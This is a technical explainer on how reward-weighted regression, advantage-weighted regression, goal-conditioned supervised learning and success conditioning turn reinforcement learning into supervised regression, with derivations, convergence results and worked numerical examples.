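# Reinforcement learning through supervised learning: how reward-weighted regression, Upside-Down RL, goal-conditioned supervised learning and Decision Transformer relate

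## Background: three ways to turn experience into regression

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them over time. Supervised learning is easier because its training examples already include the right answer. It fits a function from input to answer, as when a regression predicts house prices from floor area. Rewards don't identify the right action. For example, a reward of 3 after one move doesn't show whether another move would have earned 5.

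Even so, researchers have found several ways to train agents by supervised learning alone. They record the agent's actions and the outcomes, then fit a model that predicts each action from the situation and, in some versions, from the outcome. Reward-weighted regression, Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, goal-conditioned supervised learning and Decision Transformer all work roughly this way, and under some important assumptions they are versions of the same loop.

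### States, policies and returns

At each step the environment is in some state $s$. The agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, and the environment moves to a new state. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. An environment is deterministic if an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and stochastic otherwise. When the current observation leaves out relevant information, such as the reward collected so far, researchers usually add it to the state.

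A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy through one episode, from a starting state to the end of the task, produces a trajectory: the sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return is the total reward over the episode, or from a given step $t$ to its end:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Many textbooks shrink later rewards by a discount factor, partly to keep the sum finite in tasks that never end, but episodes that end do not need discounting.

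The same policy can earn different returns from the same state, because the policy and the environment may both involve chance. Two averages deal with this. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ from then on. Averaging $Q$ over the policy's own choices gives back $V$:

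$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sorts the ordinary methods by what they learn: values, a policy, or a model of the environment. Value-based methods estimate $Q^*$, the action value under the best possible policy, from Bellman's equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big]$$

Q-learning, the standard example, uses each transition from $s$ to the next state $s'$ to move its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the observed reward plus its highest estimate for any action at $s'$. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate.

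Policy-gradient methods skip the maximisation and adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return $J$:

$$\nabla J \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q^\pi(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

The expectation is over the states and actions that the policy itself visits. REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, uses the observed return in place of $Q$. As Murphy notes, policy gradients converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, whereas Q-learning can diverge once a neural network replaces the table of values. However, policy gradient estimates vary a lot from batch to batch, and learning can be slow.

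### Fitting a policy by maximum likelihood

Supervised learning offers a fixed target instead. Suppose a log holds $N$ pairs $(s_i, a_i)$ that some old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ produced. A maximum-likelihood fit picks the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the log loss:

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The minimiser is easy to find if the policy can take any form at all, because each state then becomes a separate problem. Fix a state and let $p(a)$ be the share of its visits in which the agent took action $a$. The average loss in that state splits into two parts:

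$$-\sum_a p(a)\log \pi(a) \;=\; -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a) \;+\; \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The first part does not depend on $\pi$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $\pi$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. So the best fit matches the frequencies in the data. If the agent turned left on 7 of 10 visits to a junction, the fitted policy turns left with probability 0.7.

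The same argument holds if the policy takes an extra input $x$ alongside the state. The fit then reproduces $P(a \mid s, x)$, the distribution of actions among records that share both $s$ and $x$. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) assumes this ideal setting, with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the policy, to study what the training loop can achieve in principle.

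In practice, a neural network shares parameters between states, so it cannot match every frequency separately. With continuous actions, the policy often outputs a bell curve of fixed width around a predicted action. The log loss then reduces to squared error, as in ordinary regression, and the policy can learn only the average action. If half the recorded drivers swerved left around an obstacle and half swerved right, the average is straight ahead. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) compared single bell curves with a probability for each of many discrete action bins on a set of low-dimensional goal-reaching tasks, and the bins did as well or better on all of them.

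### Three fits to the same data

Emmons and colleagues describe the whole family as "conditional, filtered, or weighted" imitation. The baseline is plain imitation, or behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the logged data unchanged. By the argument above, its ideal result is $\pi_{\text{old}}$, with no improvement.

Weighted imitation multiplies each record's loss by a non-negative weight. With the return as the weight, the fit minimises $-\sum_i G_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$, and the earlier derivation goes through with weighted shares in place of plain ones. The total weight on action $a$ in state $s$ is the number of times the agent took it, multiplied by the average return that followed. In the long run this is proportional to $\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$, where $Q$ and $V$ are the old policy's values. Dividing by the sum over all actions, which is $V(s)$, gives

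$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Actions with above-average returns gain probability and the others lose it. The first gradient step on this weighted loss, starting from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, is the REINFORCE policy-gradient step. REINFORCE then collects new data, while the regression keeps its data and loss weights fixed and runs to completion.

Filtering is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1, so the learner discards the failures and imitates the rest. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, notes that it is widely used to train language models, where developers sample many answers and retrain the model on the good ones.

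Conditioned imitation keeps every record and adds the outcome as an input. The outcome, written $\omega$, can be a return, a state that the agent reached later, or any other function of the trajectory. The fit produces an outcome-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, \omega)$, and at test time the user supplies the outcome they would like to see. What this policy does follows from Bayes' rule. Write the joint probability of action and outcome in two ways:

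$$P(a, \omega \mid s) = P(a \mid s)\,P(\omega \mid s, a) = P(\omega \mid s)\,P(a \mid s, \omega)$$

In the data, $P(a \mid s)$ is the old policy, and $P(a \mid s, \omega)$ is what the ideal fit reproduces. Dividing through by $P(\omega \mid s)$ gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, \omega) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\omega \mid s, a)}{P(\omega \mid s)}$$

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) state this identity for returns in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, and most of the theory of these methods starts from it. The fraction compares the chance of the outcome after action $a$ with its chance overall, so an action gains probability exactly when it makes the outcome more likely than usual. An action the old policy never took has probability zero, whatever outcome is requested. Both probabilities also depend on the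 old policy's later actions, so an action gets no credit for an outcome it would lead to only if a better policy took over afterwards.

The identity is undefined for an outcome that never follows state $s$, because the denominator is then zero. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) restates it with probability densities for continuous returns, and imposes it only where the fraction is well defined. A trained network will still output some action when asked for an outcome that cannot follow $s$, but that action depends on how the network happens to generalise.

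The weighted fit depends on the average return that follows an action, while the fit conditioned on a return of, say, 3 depends on how often the action leads to exactly 3. Other possible returns affect the conditioned fit only through their total probability.

### Ten episodes from one state

A small log illustrates the difference. Every episode starts in the same state, lasts one step, and offers two actions. The agent took "safe" five times and got a return of 1 each time. It took "gamble" five times and got a return of 3 once and 0 four times. We treat these frequencies as the true probabilities, which is generous because only one gamble episode had a nonzero return. The action values are then 1 for safe and $3/5 = 0.6$ for gamble.

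| Fit | Probability of safe | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 50% | 0.8 |
| Weighted by return | 62.5% | 0.85 |
| Conditioned on a return of 3 | 0% | 0.6 |
| Conditioned on a return of 1 | 100% | 1.0 |

Plain imitation copies the even split. With weighting, the safe episodes have a total weight of 5 and the gambles 3, so safe gets $5/8$ of the probability. The mean return rises only from 0.8 to $5/8 \times 1 + 3/8 \times 0.6 = 0.85$. A value-based learner would compare 1 with 0.6 and always choose safe.

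The natural return to condition on is 3, the highest in the log. A gamble returns 3 one time in five, and one episode in ten returns 3 overall, so Bayes' rule gives gamble a probability of $0.5 \times 0.2 / 0.1 = 1$. The resulting policy always gambles and earns 0.6 on average, which is worse than the behaviour it learned from. Conditioning on 1 gives safe a probability of $0.5 \times 1 / 0.5 = 1$. Always playing safe is the best policy available, but the user has to know to request 1. Conditioning on 2 is undefined because no episode returned 2.

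If gambling had always returned 3, conditioning on 3 would have been correct. The general problem is chance in the environment. In Russo's words, a policy that imitates the actions of successful trajectories "cannot re-create the luck".

### Hindsight relabelling

Conditioned imitation needs an outcome label on every record. The easiest way to get one is to treat whatever the agent achieved in a trajectory as if it had been the goal from the start. This is called hindsight relabelling, and *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) brought it into wide use. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary RL algorithm would learn little from the miss, but the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The relabelling is valid because the goal affects only which actions the agent chooses,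 not how the environment responds to them.

The first test was a toy problem in which the state is a string of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent receives $-1$ at every step until the string matches a target. Random play almost never reaches a long target, so the agent receives only $-1$. DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, solved the task only up to 13 bits. With relabelled episodes added to its training data, it solved it with 50 bits. On three simulated robot-arm tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up a box and placing it), a standard RL algorithm with success-or-failure rewards failed at all three, but with relabelling it solved them almost perfectly. Using the final state of the episode as the substitute goal worked, but drawing several goals from states that the agent reached later in the same episode worked best, and only that variant came close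 to solving the sliding task.

Andrychowicz and colleagues relabelled data for a method that learns a value function. They also kept a copy of each transition with its original goal, so the failures stayed in the data as failures. The supervised methods instead imitate the relabelled data. They treat each recorded action as a demonstration of how to reach whatever followed, regardless of what the agent was trying to do. Emmons and colleagues explain that poor experience for one task may be excellent experience for another.

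This scheme treats every example as a success at reaching the outcome it produced. In the ten-episode log, this is a drawback because the four gambles that returned 0 become demonstrations of how to get 0, so the fit for a return of 3 uses only the one lucky gamble.

### One fit or many

The same regression can be used offline or online. Offline learning trains on a fixed dataset that someone else or an earlier policy has collected. The agent never acts during training, which Wachi and colleagues consider an advantage where a bad action could do damage. In online learning, the agent collects new trajectories with its current policy, and the supervised methods label them, fit the next policy, and repeat. In the formulas above, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is then the policy from the previous round. If the agent also trains on stored episodes from earlier rounds, as many practical versions do, $\pi_{\text{old}}$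 is the mixture of policies that collected the training data.

The same rule can give very different results offline and online. Offline, the return-weighted fit to the ten episodes stops at 62.5% safe, because refitting the same records with the same weights changes nothing. Online, about 62.5% of the episodes in the next batch would be safe. Weighting that batch by return raises the probability of safe to $0.625 / 0.85$, or about 74%, and another round raises it to about 82%. Each round multiplies the odds of safe by $1/0.6$, so repeated rounds converge to the policy that a value learner would have chosen at once.

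Repetition can also lock in a mistake. If the user keeps requesting a return of 3, the next batch contains only gambles, so the policy's probability of playing safe falls to zero. It stays at zero in later rounds because each conditioned fit multiplies the previous policy's probabilities. The agent can return to the safe action only if it sometimes explores at random or keeps its older episodes in the training data.

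## Reward-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) repeats the return-weighted fit online, using each round's policy to collect data for the next. This loop reaches the best policy in a wide class of problems if rewards are positive, the first policy tries every action, and each fit is exact. Practical versions relax these conditions, and most use weights other than the plain return.

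### From one state to whole episodes

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the earliest version in 1989 for problems with a single state. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (1997), Dayan and Hinton explained why it works by mapping it to expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit models with hidden variables.

Scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and imagine that each action triggers an event called "success" with probability equal to its reward $r(a)$. The mean reward $J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)$ is then the probability of success, and the action is the hidden variable. EM first works out how likely each action is, given that success occurred under the old policy:

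$$q(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,r(a)}{J(\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

It then fits the new policy to $q$ by maximum likelihood. The mean reward cannot fall, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

$$\log\frac{J(\pi)}{J(\pi_{\text{old}})} = \log\sum_a q(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)} \;\ge\; \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}$$

The right-hand side is zero for the old policy and rises whenever a policy fits the reward-weighted data better. So any policy that fits better than the old one earns a higher mean reward, even if the fit is incomplete. Dayan and Hinton emphasise that this guarantee holds even when the parameters change a lot. A policy-gradient step, by contrast, is safe only if it is small.

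*Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) generalised Dayan and Hinton's framework to include states, so that learning became a reward-weighted regression from states to actions. Peters and Schaal applied it to robot control in which a reward immediately follows each action. Existing methods were too slow or required random trial movements, which a physical robot can't safely make. Their algorithm transformed the rewards to speed up convergence and learned without "dangerous jumps in solution space".

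Wierstra and colleagues in 2008 and, separately, Kober and Peters in 2011 extended reward-weighted regression to full episodes. In an episode, an action also affects later states, so they weighted each action by the return that followed it.

### The exact update

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, write round $n$ as a single optimisation problem:

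$$\pi_{n+1} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_n,\; a \sim \pi_n}\big[\,Q_n(s,a)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

Here $Q_n$ and $V_n$ are the values of policy $\pi_n$, and $d_n(s)$ measures how often that policy visits state $s$. If the policy can take any form, the solution is the return-weighted fit from the background section, with $\pi_n$ as the old policy:

$$\pi_{n+1}(a \mid s) = \pi_n(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q_n(s,a)}{V_n(s)}$$

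The visit frequencies cancel, but they matter again when a neural network represents the policy, because reducing the error in one state can increase it in another. Each state then counts in proportion to $d_n(s)\,V_n(s)$, so the fit is most accurate in states that the agent visits often and that have high values.

### Why one update never lowers the value

Suppose the agent uses the new policy for one step from state $s$ and the old policy afterwards. Its expected return is the average of $Q_n$ under the new policy. Substituting the update gives

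$$\sum_a \pi_{n+1}(a \mid s)\,Q_n(s,a) - V_n(s) = \frac{\sum_a \pi_n(a \mid s)\,Q_n(s,a)^2 - V_n(s)^2}{V_n(s)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{a \sim \pi_n}[Q_n(s,a)]}{V_n(s)}$$

The numerator is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is the variance of $Q_n$ across the old policy's actions. A variance cannot be negative, so taking one step with the new policy and then following the old one is at least as good as following the old one throughout, in every state. The same argument applies at each later step, so $V_{n+1}(s) \ge V_n(s)$ in all states, with a strict gain wherever the variance is positive.

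The formula gives the correct gain in the ten-episode example. The two actions have values 1 and 0.6, and the old policy chooses them equally often, so the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.04. The predicted gain is $0.04/0.8 = 0.05$, which matches the rise from 0.8 to 0.85.

A policy that always takes the same action has zero variance, so the update leaves it unchanged, even if the action is bad. Progress also slows as the policy concentrates on good actions, because less variance remains.

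### Convergence to the best policy

A policy can improve in every round and still level off below the optimum. Štrupl and colleagues ruled this out under the assumptions that rewards are strictly positive and bounded, that a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks later rewards, and that the first policy gives every action a positive probability. Each round must also use the exact $Q_n$ and $V_n$, which amounts to having unlimited data, and set the policy exactly to the formula. States and actions may be finite or continuous, but in the continuous case rewards and transition probabilities must vary continuously, as must the first policy across actions.

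The proof has four steps:

1. The values rise in every round, and they can never exceed the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$. They therefore approach limits, $V_L$ and $Q_L$, and $Q_L(s,a)$ equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average of $V_L$ over next states.
2. Take an action $b$ that maximises $Q_L$ in some state, and a worse action $a$. Dividing one update by the other cancels $V_n$, so
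$$\frac{\pi_n(a \mid s)}{\pi_n(b \mid s)} = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(b \mid s)}\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{Q_i(s,a)}{Q_i(s,b)}$$
From some round onwards every factor stays below a constant smaller than 1, and the ratio shrinks to zero. This is where the proof needs $\pi_0(b \mid s) > 0$.
3. The policy therefore ends up choosing only actions that maximise $Q_L$, which means that $V_L(s) = \max_a Q_L(s,a)$.
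4. Combining this with the first step gives Bellman's equation for the best possible policy. With discounting it has only one solution, so $V_L$ and $Q_L$ are the optimal values.

With a finite number of states and actions, the gap to the optimal value eventually shrinks at least geometrically, at a rate that depends on how close the second-best action's value is to the best one's. With two actions worth 2 and 1, the gap eventually shrinks by about half each round, so no bound faster than geometric can hold in general. Convergence can be much slower with continuous actions. If each action $a$ between 0 and 1 is worth $1+a$, and the first policy is uniform, the gap after $n$ rounds is about $2/n$. This is because some actions are always only slightly worse than the best one, and the update takes many rounds to shift probability away from them.

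The geometric bound takes effect only after an unspecified number of rounds. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, studied the same update in finite problems and counted the rounds explicitly. Their assumptions are also weaker. Some rewards may be zero, as long as the first policy has a positive expected return from every state before the end. The first policy may also leave out some actions, in which case the update converges to the best policy that uses only the actions the first policy includes.

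For a single state with values between 0 and 1, Brun and Sun guarantee a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ once

$$n \ge \frac{\log\big((1-D)/(D\varepsilon)\big)}{\log E}$$

where $D$ is the first policy's probability of choosing a best action and $E$ is the best value divided by the second-best. In the ten-episode example, $D = 0.5$ and $E = 1/0.6$, so 10 rounds are enough for a gap of 0.01. The update actually gets there in 8.

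For discounted problems with many states, their bound grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^p$, where $p$ depends on the problem and can be very large. Value iteration, which applies Bellman's equation directly, needs only a number of rounds proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The bound is a worst case, so RWR may do better in practice. Brun and Sun add that slowness has a benefit, because the policy doesn't change abruptly and keeps trying every action it started with, so the agent can keep estimating $Q_n$ from its own episodes.

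Štrupl and colleagues also ran the update on a small grid divided by walls into four rooms. The agent moves one square at a time from the top-left corner and must reach the bottom-right. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0.001, which keeps all rewards positive as the theorem requires. The discount factor is 0.9, so even an endless run of the small rewards adds only 0.01. Over 100 runs from different random policies, the error in the values fell smoothly and the policies converged to the optimum. The experiment used $Q_n$ and $V_n$ computed from the known rules of the grid, so it illustrates the theorem but doesn't test how RWR performs with noisy estimates or a neural network.

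### The trouble with exponential weights

Many tasks include penalties that can make returns negative, and a negative return cannot serve as a weight. The simplest remedy is to add a constant to every reward. This preserves the ranking of policies in a discounted problem that never ends, but the user has to know the lowest possible reward, and learning slows down. Adding 10 to every return in the ten-episode example changes them from 1 and 0.6 to 11 and 10.6. Each round then multiplies the odds of the better action by 1.04 instead of 1.67, so it takes about 14 rounds to change the odds as much as one round did before.

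The common alternative is to weight by $e^{G/\beta}$, where $G$ is the return and $\beta$ is a positive number called the temperature. These weights are always positive and increase with the return. Peters and Schaal had argued that strictly increasing transformations of this general kind leave the best policy unchanged. Štrupl and colleagues found a counterexample with one state and two actions. The first action always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 2 one time in three and otherwise 0, for an average of 2/3. If $3^r$ replaces each reward $r$, the first action has an expected reward of 3 and the second has an expected reward of $(9+1+1)/3 = 11/3$. RWR on the transformed rewards therefore converges to the worse action.

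The cause is that an exponential rewards spread as well as a high average. For a large temperature,

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{G/\beta}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{2\beta}$$

so a risky action gets a bonus in proportion to its variance. In the ten-episode example, any temperature below about 2.24 makes the gamble look better than the safe action, and repeated rounds lead to a policy that always gambles.

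Raising the temperature $\beta$ shrinks the bonus but causes the slowdown described above. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{G/\beta}$ is close to $1 + G/\beta$, which is proportional to $G + \beta$, so the effect is the same as adding a constant $\beta$ to the return. The distortion disappears in a deterministic environment, because the best policy follows the path with the highest return, and that path also has the highest exponential. In stochastic environments, the convergence theorem does not apply to exponential weights.

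### Advantage-weighted regression

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, kept the exponential but changed what goes into it and which data the policy trains on. Their method, AWR, weights each action by

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{G - V(s)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where a second regression fits $V(s)$ to the observed returns. The difference $G - V(s)$ estimates the advantage $A(s,a)$, meaning how much better the action did than the average from that state. AWR also trains on a replay buffer, a store of recent episodes from several past policies, whereas standard RWR discards its data after each round.

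The weights come from a constrained optimisation problem. Let $\mu$ be the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the data. The new policy should have a high average advantage over $\mu$ but stay close to it, because the estimates are reliable only near the data. In each state this means maximising

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

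where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is $\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta}$. Fitting a network to $\pi^*$ by maximum likelihood, with actions drawn from $\mu$, gives a regression with exponential weights.

The derivation uses the average return after an action, but the algorithm exponentiates individual noisy returns, which brings back some of the preference for risky actions. Peng and colleagues reduce the noise with TD($\lambda$), which replaces the later part of each return with value estimates. They also cap very large weights.

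Subtracting $V(s)$ doesn't change an exact fit, because it multiplies every weight in a state by the same factor, $e^{-V(s)/\beta}$, which cancels when the weights are normalised. The benefit must therefore come when the network can't fit every state exactly. Without the baseline, states with high returns get exponentially larger weights than other states, and the network fits the others poorly.

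In practice the benefit was large. Peng and colleagues compared methods on standard simulated control tasks, averaging the final return over five training runs. The comparison included the widely used algorithms PPO (a policy-gradient method) and SAC (which learns action values).

| Task | PPO | SAC | RWR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,161 | 5,909 | 181 | 5,067 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,920 | 9,297 | 1,400 | 9,136 |
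| Hopper | 1,391 | 2,769 | 605 | 3,405 |
| Humanoid | 695 | 8,048 | 509 | 4,996 |
| Walker2d | 2,617 | 5,805 | 406 | 5,813 |

AWR came close to or beat SAC on every task except Humanoid, but it needed more data. Plain RWR performed poorly on every task. When Peng and colleagues removed AWR's components one at a time, the baseline and the replay buffer proved the most important. Training was unstable with a small buffer, and a large buffer made it more stable but slower, because the new policy has to stay close to the mixture of old policies in the buffer.

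AWR also works offline, with a fixed dataset in place of the buffer. On datasets of a million steps from a trained policy, it matched or beat that policy. It never estimates the value of actions missing from the data, which is a common source of failure for methods based on Q-learning.

### One gradient step or many

In each round, AWR collects about 2,000 steps of experience and takes 1,000 gradient steps on the policy, where REINFORCE would take one. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the range between these two numbers of gradient steps. Its algorithm, RE($S$), takes $S$ gradient steps on each batch of reward-weighted data before the updated policy collects the next one.

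Suppose there is one state and the mean reward of action $a$ is $\mu(a)$. The expected gradient on a batch from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\mu(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a)\big] = -J(\pi_{\text{old}})\;\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi\big), \qquad q(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\mu(a)}{J(\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

The distribution $q$ is the RWR update, so every step on the batch moves the policy towards the full regression. With $S = 1$, the data always come from the current policy, and the step is REINFORCE. With very large $S$, the policy reaches $q$, and the round is RWR. For values in between, the data are out of date, so the gradient is no longer the policy gradient. The steps still help because, by Dayan and Hinton's inequality, any better fit to the weighted batch raises the mean reward.

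Wang and colleagues proved that RE($S$) converges to the best action for every fixed $S$ if the learning rate is small enough. Their proof is for a single state with positive mean rewards, one best action and a softmax policy with one adjustable score per action, and it uses exact expected gradients rather than sampled ones. The gap to the best reward eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ for every $S$, where $T$ is the total number of gradient steps.

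The $1/T$ rate is consistent with the faster geometric rate for exact RWR. Progress in one batch is roughly the smaller of $d$ and $\eta S d^2$, where $d$ is the current gap and $\eta$ is the learning rate. While the gap is large, $S$ steps are enough to get near the regression's solution, and each batch removes a constant fraction of the gap. Once the gap falls to around $1/(\eta S)$, the gradients are too small for $S$ steps to complete the fit, and progress slows to the $1/T$ rate. A larger $S$ therefore prolongs the geometric phase. In one experiment with 100 actions, training with a large $S$ lagged behind REINFORCE at first and then caught up.

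Reusing old data can also make learning much faster. Suppose there are $K \ge 3$ actions and the first policy gives the best one a small probability $x$. REINFORCE needs at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ steps to get close to the best reward. With $S$ on the order of $1/x$, about $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$ steps are enough. For three actions and $x = 0.01$, these expressions equal 10,000 and about 460, ignoring constants.

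REINFORCE is slow here because it first moves towards the second-best action, whose probability is easier to increase. This lowers the best action's probability and therefore its gradient. The full regression multiplies the odds of the best action against every other action by more than 1, however rare the best action is. In an experiment where the two best actions had rewards of 1 and 0.7, REINFORCE's reward stayed near 0.7 for a long time, while RE(512) kept improving.

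Wang and colleagues were motivated by language models, which developers often train for many steps on one batch of answers. They leave open whether their results carry over to real models, which have many states and noisy samples.

### Fine-tuning image generators

RWR is also used to fine-tune flow and diffusion models, which generate an image by turning random noise into a picture over many small steps. Policy-gradient methods need the probability of what the model generates, and for flow models this is too expensive to compute. RWR needs only the ordinary training loss with a weight in front. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback*, describe the online version: the model generates images, a reward function scores them, and the model trains on its own images with weights $e^{\tau r(x)}$, where $\tau$ is a positive constant.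 If every round fits perfectly, the probability of image $x$ after $n$ rounds is

$$p_n(x) \propto e^{n\tau r(x)}\,p_0(x)$$

where $p_0$ is the original model. The exponential does not favour gambles here, because an image's score is fixed and the image itself plays the part of the action. The difficulty is that the model concentrates on the highest-scoring images and loses its variety. Fan and colleagues counter this with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

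*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) places many fine-tuning methods for these models in one framework. The methods aim for the distribution $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of a penalty for leaving the original model. Comparing the two formulas shows that $n$ perfect rounds of RWR give the same distribution as a penalty of strength $\alpha = 1/(n\tau)$, so stopping early has the same effect as a stronger penalty. Lee and colleagues note that a recent method, DiffusionNFT, is closely related to RWR but does not reduce exactly to their framework.

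Fan and colleagues also use the idea behind AWR. To identify which steps made an image good or bad, they train a second network to predict the final score from a half-finished image, and weight each step by how far the actual score exceeds the prediction. On Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model, the full method achieved state-of-the-art results at matching images to prompts. But as in AWR, the prediction is the same for every outcome that follows a given half-finished image, so subtracting it doesn't change what a perfectly fitted network would learn. Any gain from the prediction must come from steadier training of an imperfect network, or from the limit that Fan and colleagues place on extreme weights.

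## Imitating only the successful attempts

In many tasks, the reward records only whether an attempt succeeded, such as whether a proof is valid or a robot arm picked up a cup. Success conditioning is the simplest way to learn from such outcomes. The agent makes many attempts, and the trainer discards the failures and fits the policy to the successes by maximum likelihood. The new policy then makes the next batch of attempts.

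### One fit under three names

Let $R = 1$ for a successful attempt and $R = 0$ for a failure, with no other rewards and no discounting. The return from every step of an attempt is then $R$ itself, because the only reward comes at the end. The return-weighted loss becomes

$$-\sum_i R_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Records from failed attempts have weight 0 and records from successful attempts have weight 1, so the weighted loss has the same terms as the filtered loss for any dataset and any network.

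Conditioning on success gives the same policy by way of Bayes' rule. With 0/1 outcomes, $Q(s,a)$ is the probability of success after action $a$, and $V(s)$ is the probability of success from state $s$, so

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{success} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} = \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Imitating only the successful attempts is the reward-weighted regression (RWR) update. It gives the same policy as training on all attempts with the outcome as an input and then conditioning on success. This match requires an ideal learner, because a network that takes the outcome as an input also learns from the failures which actions go with failing, and those examples change parameters it also uses to predict successful actions.

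Brun and Sun note that the update is a conditional probability only in this setting. If rewards arrive along the way or are discounted, the ratio $Q/V$ still defines an update, but there is no event to condition on. Russo restores the event by scaling total returns to between 0 and 1 and labelling each trajectory a success with probability equal to its scaled return. This applies Dayan and Hinton's imaginary "success" to whole trajectories. In the ten-episode log, the scaled returns are 1/3 for each safe episode and 1 for the winning gamble. The expected number of successes is $5/3$ for safe and 1 for gamble, so safe gets 62.5% of the probability, as it did with weighting.

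### How much one round gains

In the derivation for RWR, one step with the new policy raised the expected return by $\operatorname{Var}(Q)/V$. Dividing by $V$ gives the relative gain, $\operatorname{Var}(Q)/V^2$. Russo proved that this number also measures how far the policy has moved. The measure is the chi-squared distance, the average squared relative change in the action probabilities:

$$\chi^2(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} - 1\right)^2 = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)} - 1\right)^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{V(s)^2}$$

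Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. The table compares a case where the choice matters a lot with one where it hardly matters.

| | Success rates 0.9 and 0.3 | Success rates 0.62 and 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Old success rate $V$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Variance of $Q$ | 0.09 | 0.0004 |
| New policy | 75% / 25% | 51.7% / 48.3% |
| New success rate | 0.75 | 0.6007 |
| Relative gain, and chi-squared distance | 25% | 0.11% |
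| Share of the gap to the best action closed | 50% | 3.3% |

In the second case, a learner that compared the two success rates would switch entirely to the better action. But success conditioning barely changes the policy, because a successful attempt gives almost no evidence of which action caused it. In tasks with several steps, the true relative gain is at least as large as the one-step figure, since later steps improve too.

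The identity could be used to estimate the improvement without running the new policy and scoring its attempts, which can take a lot of resources. Calculating the chi-squared distance requires only the two policies' action probabilities at states along the successful attempts that the trainer already has. Russo leaves open how well this works in large-scale training. One difficulty is that the identity holds only for the exact conditioned policy, so a badly fitted network could differ greatly from the original policy without performing any better.

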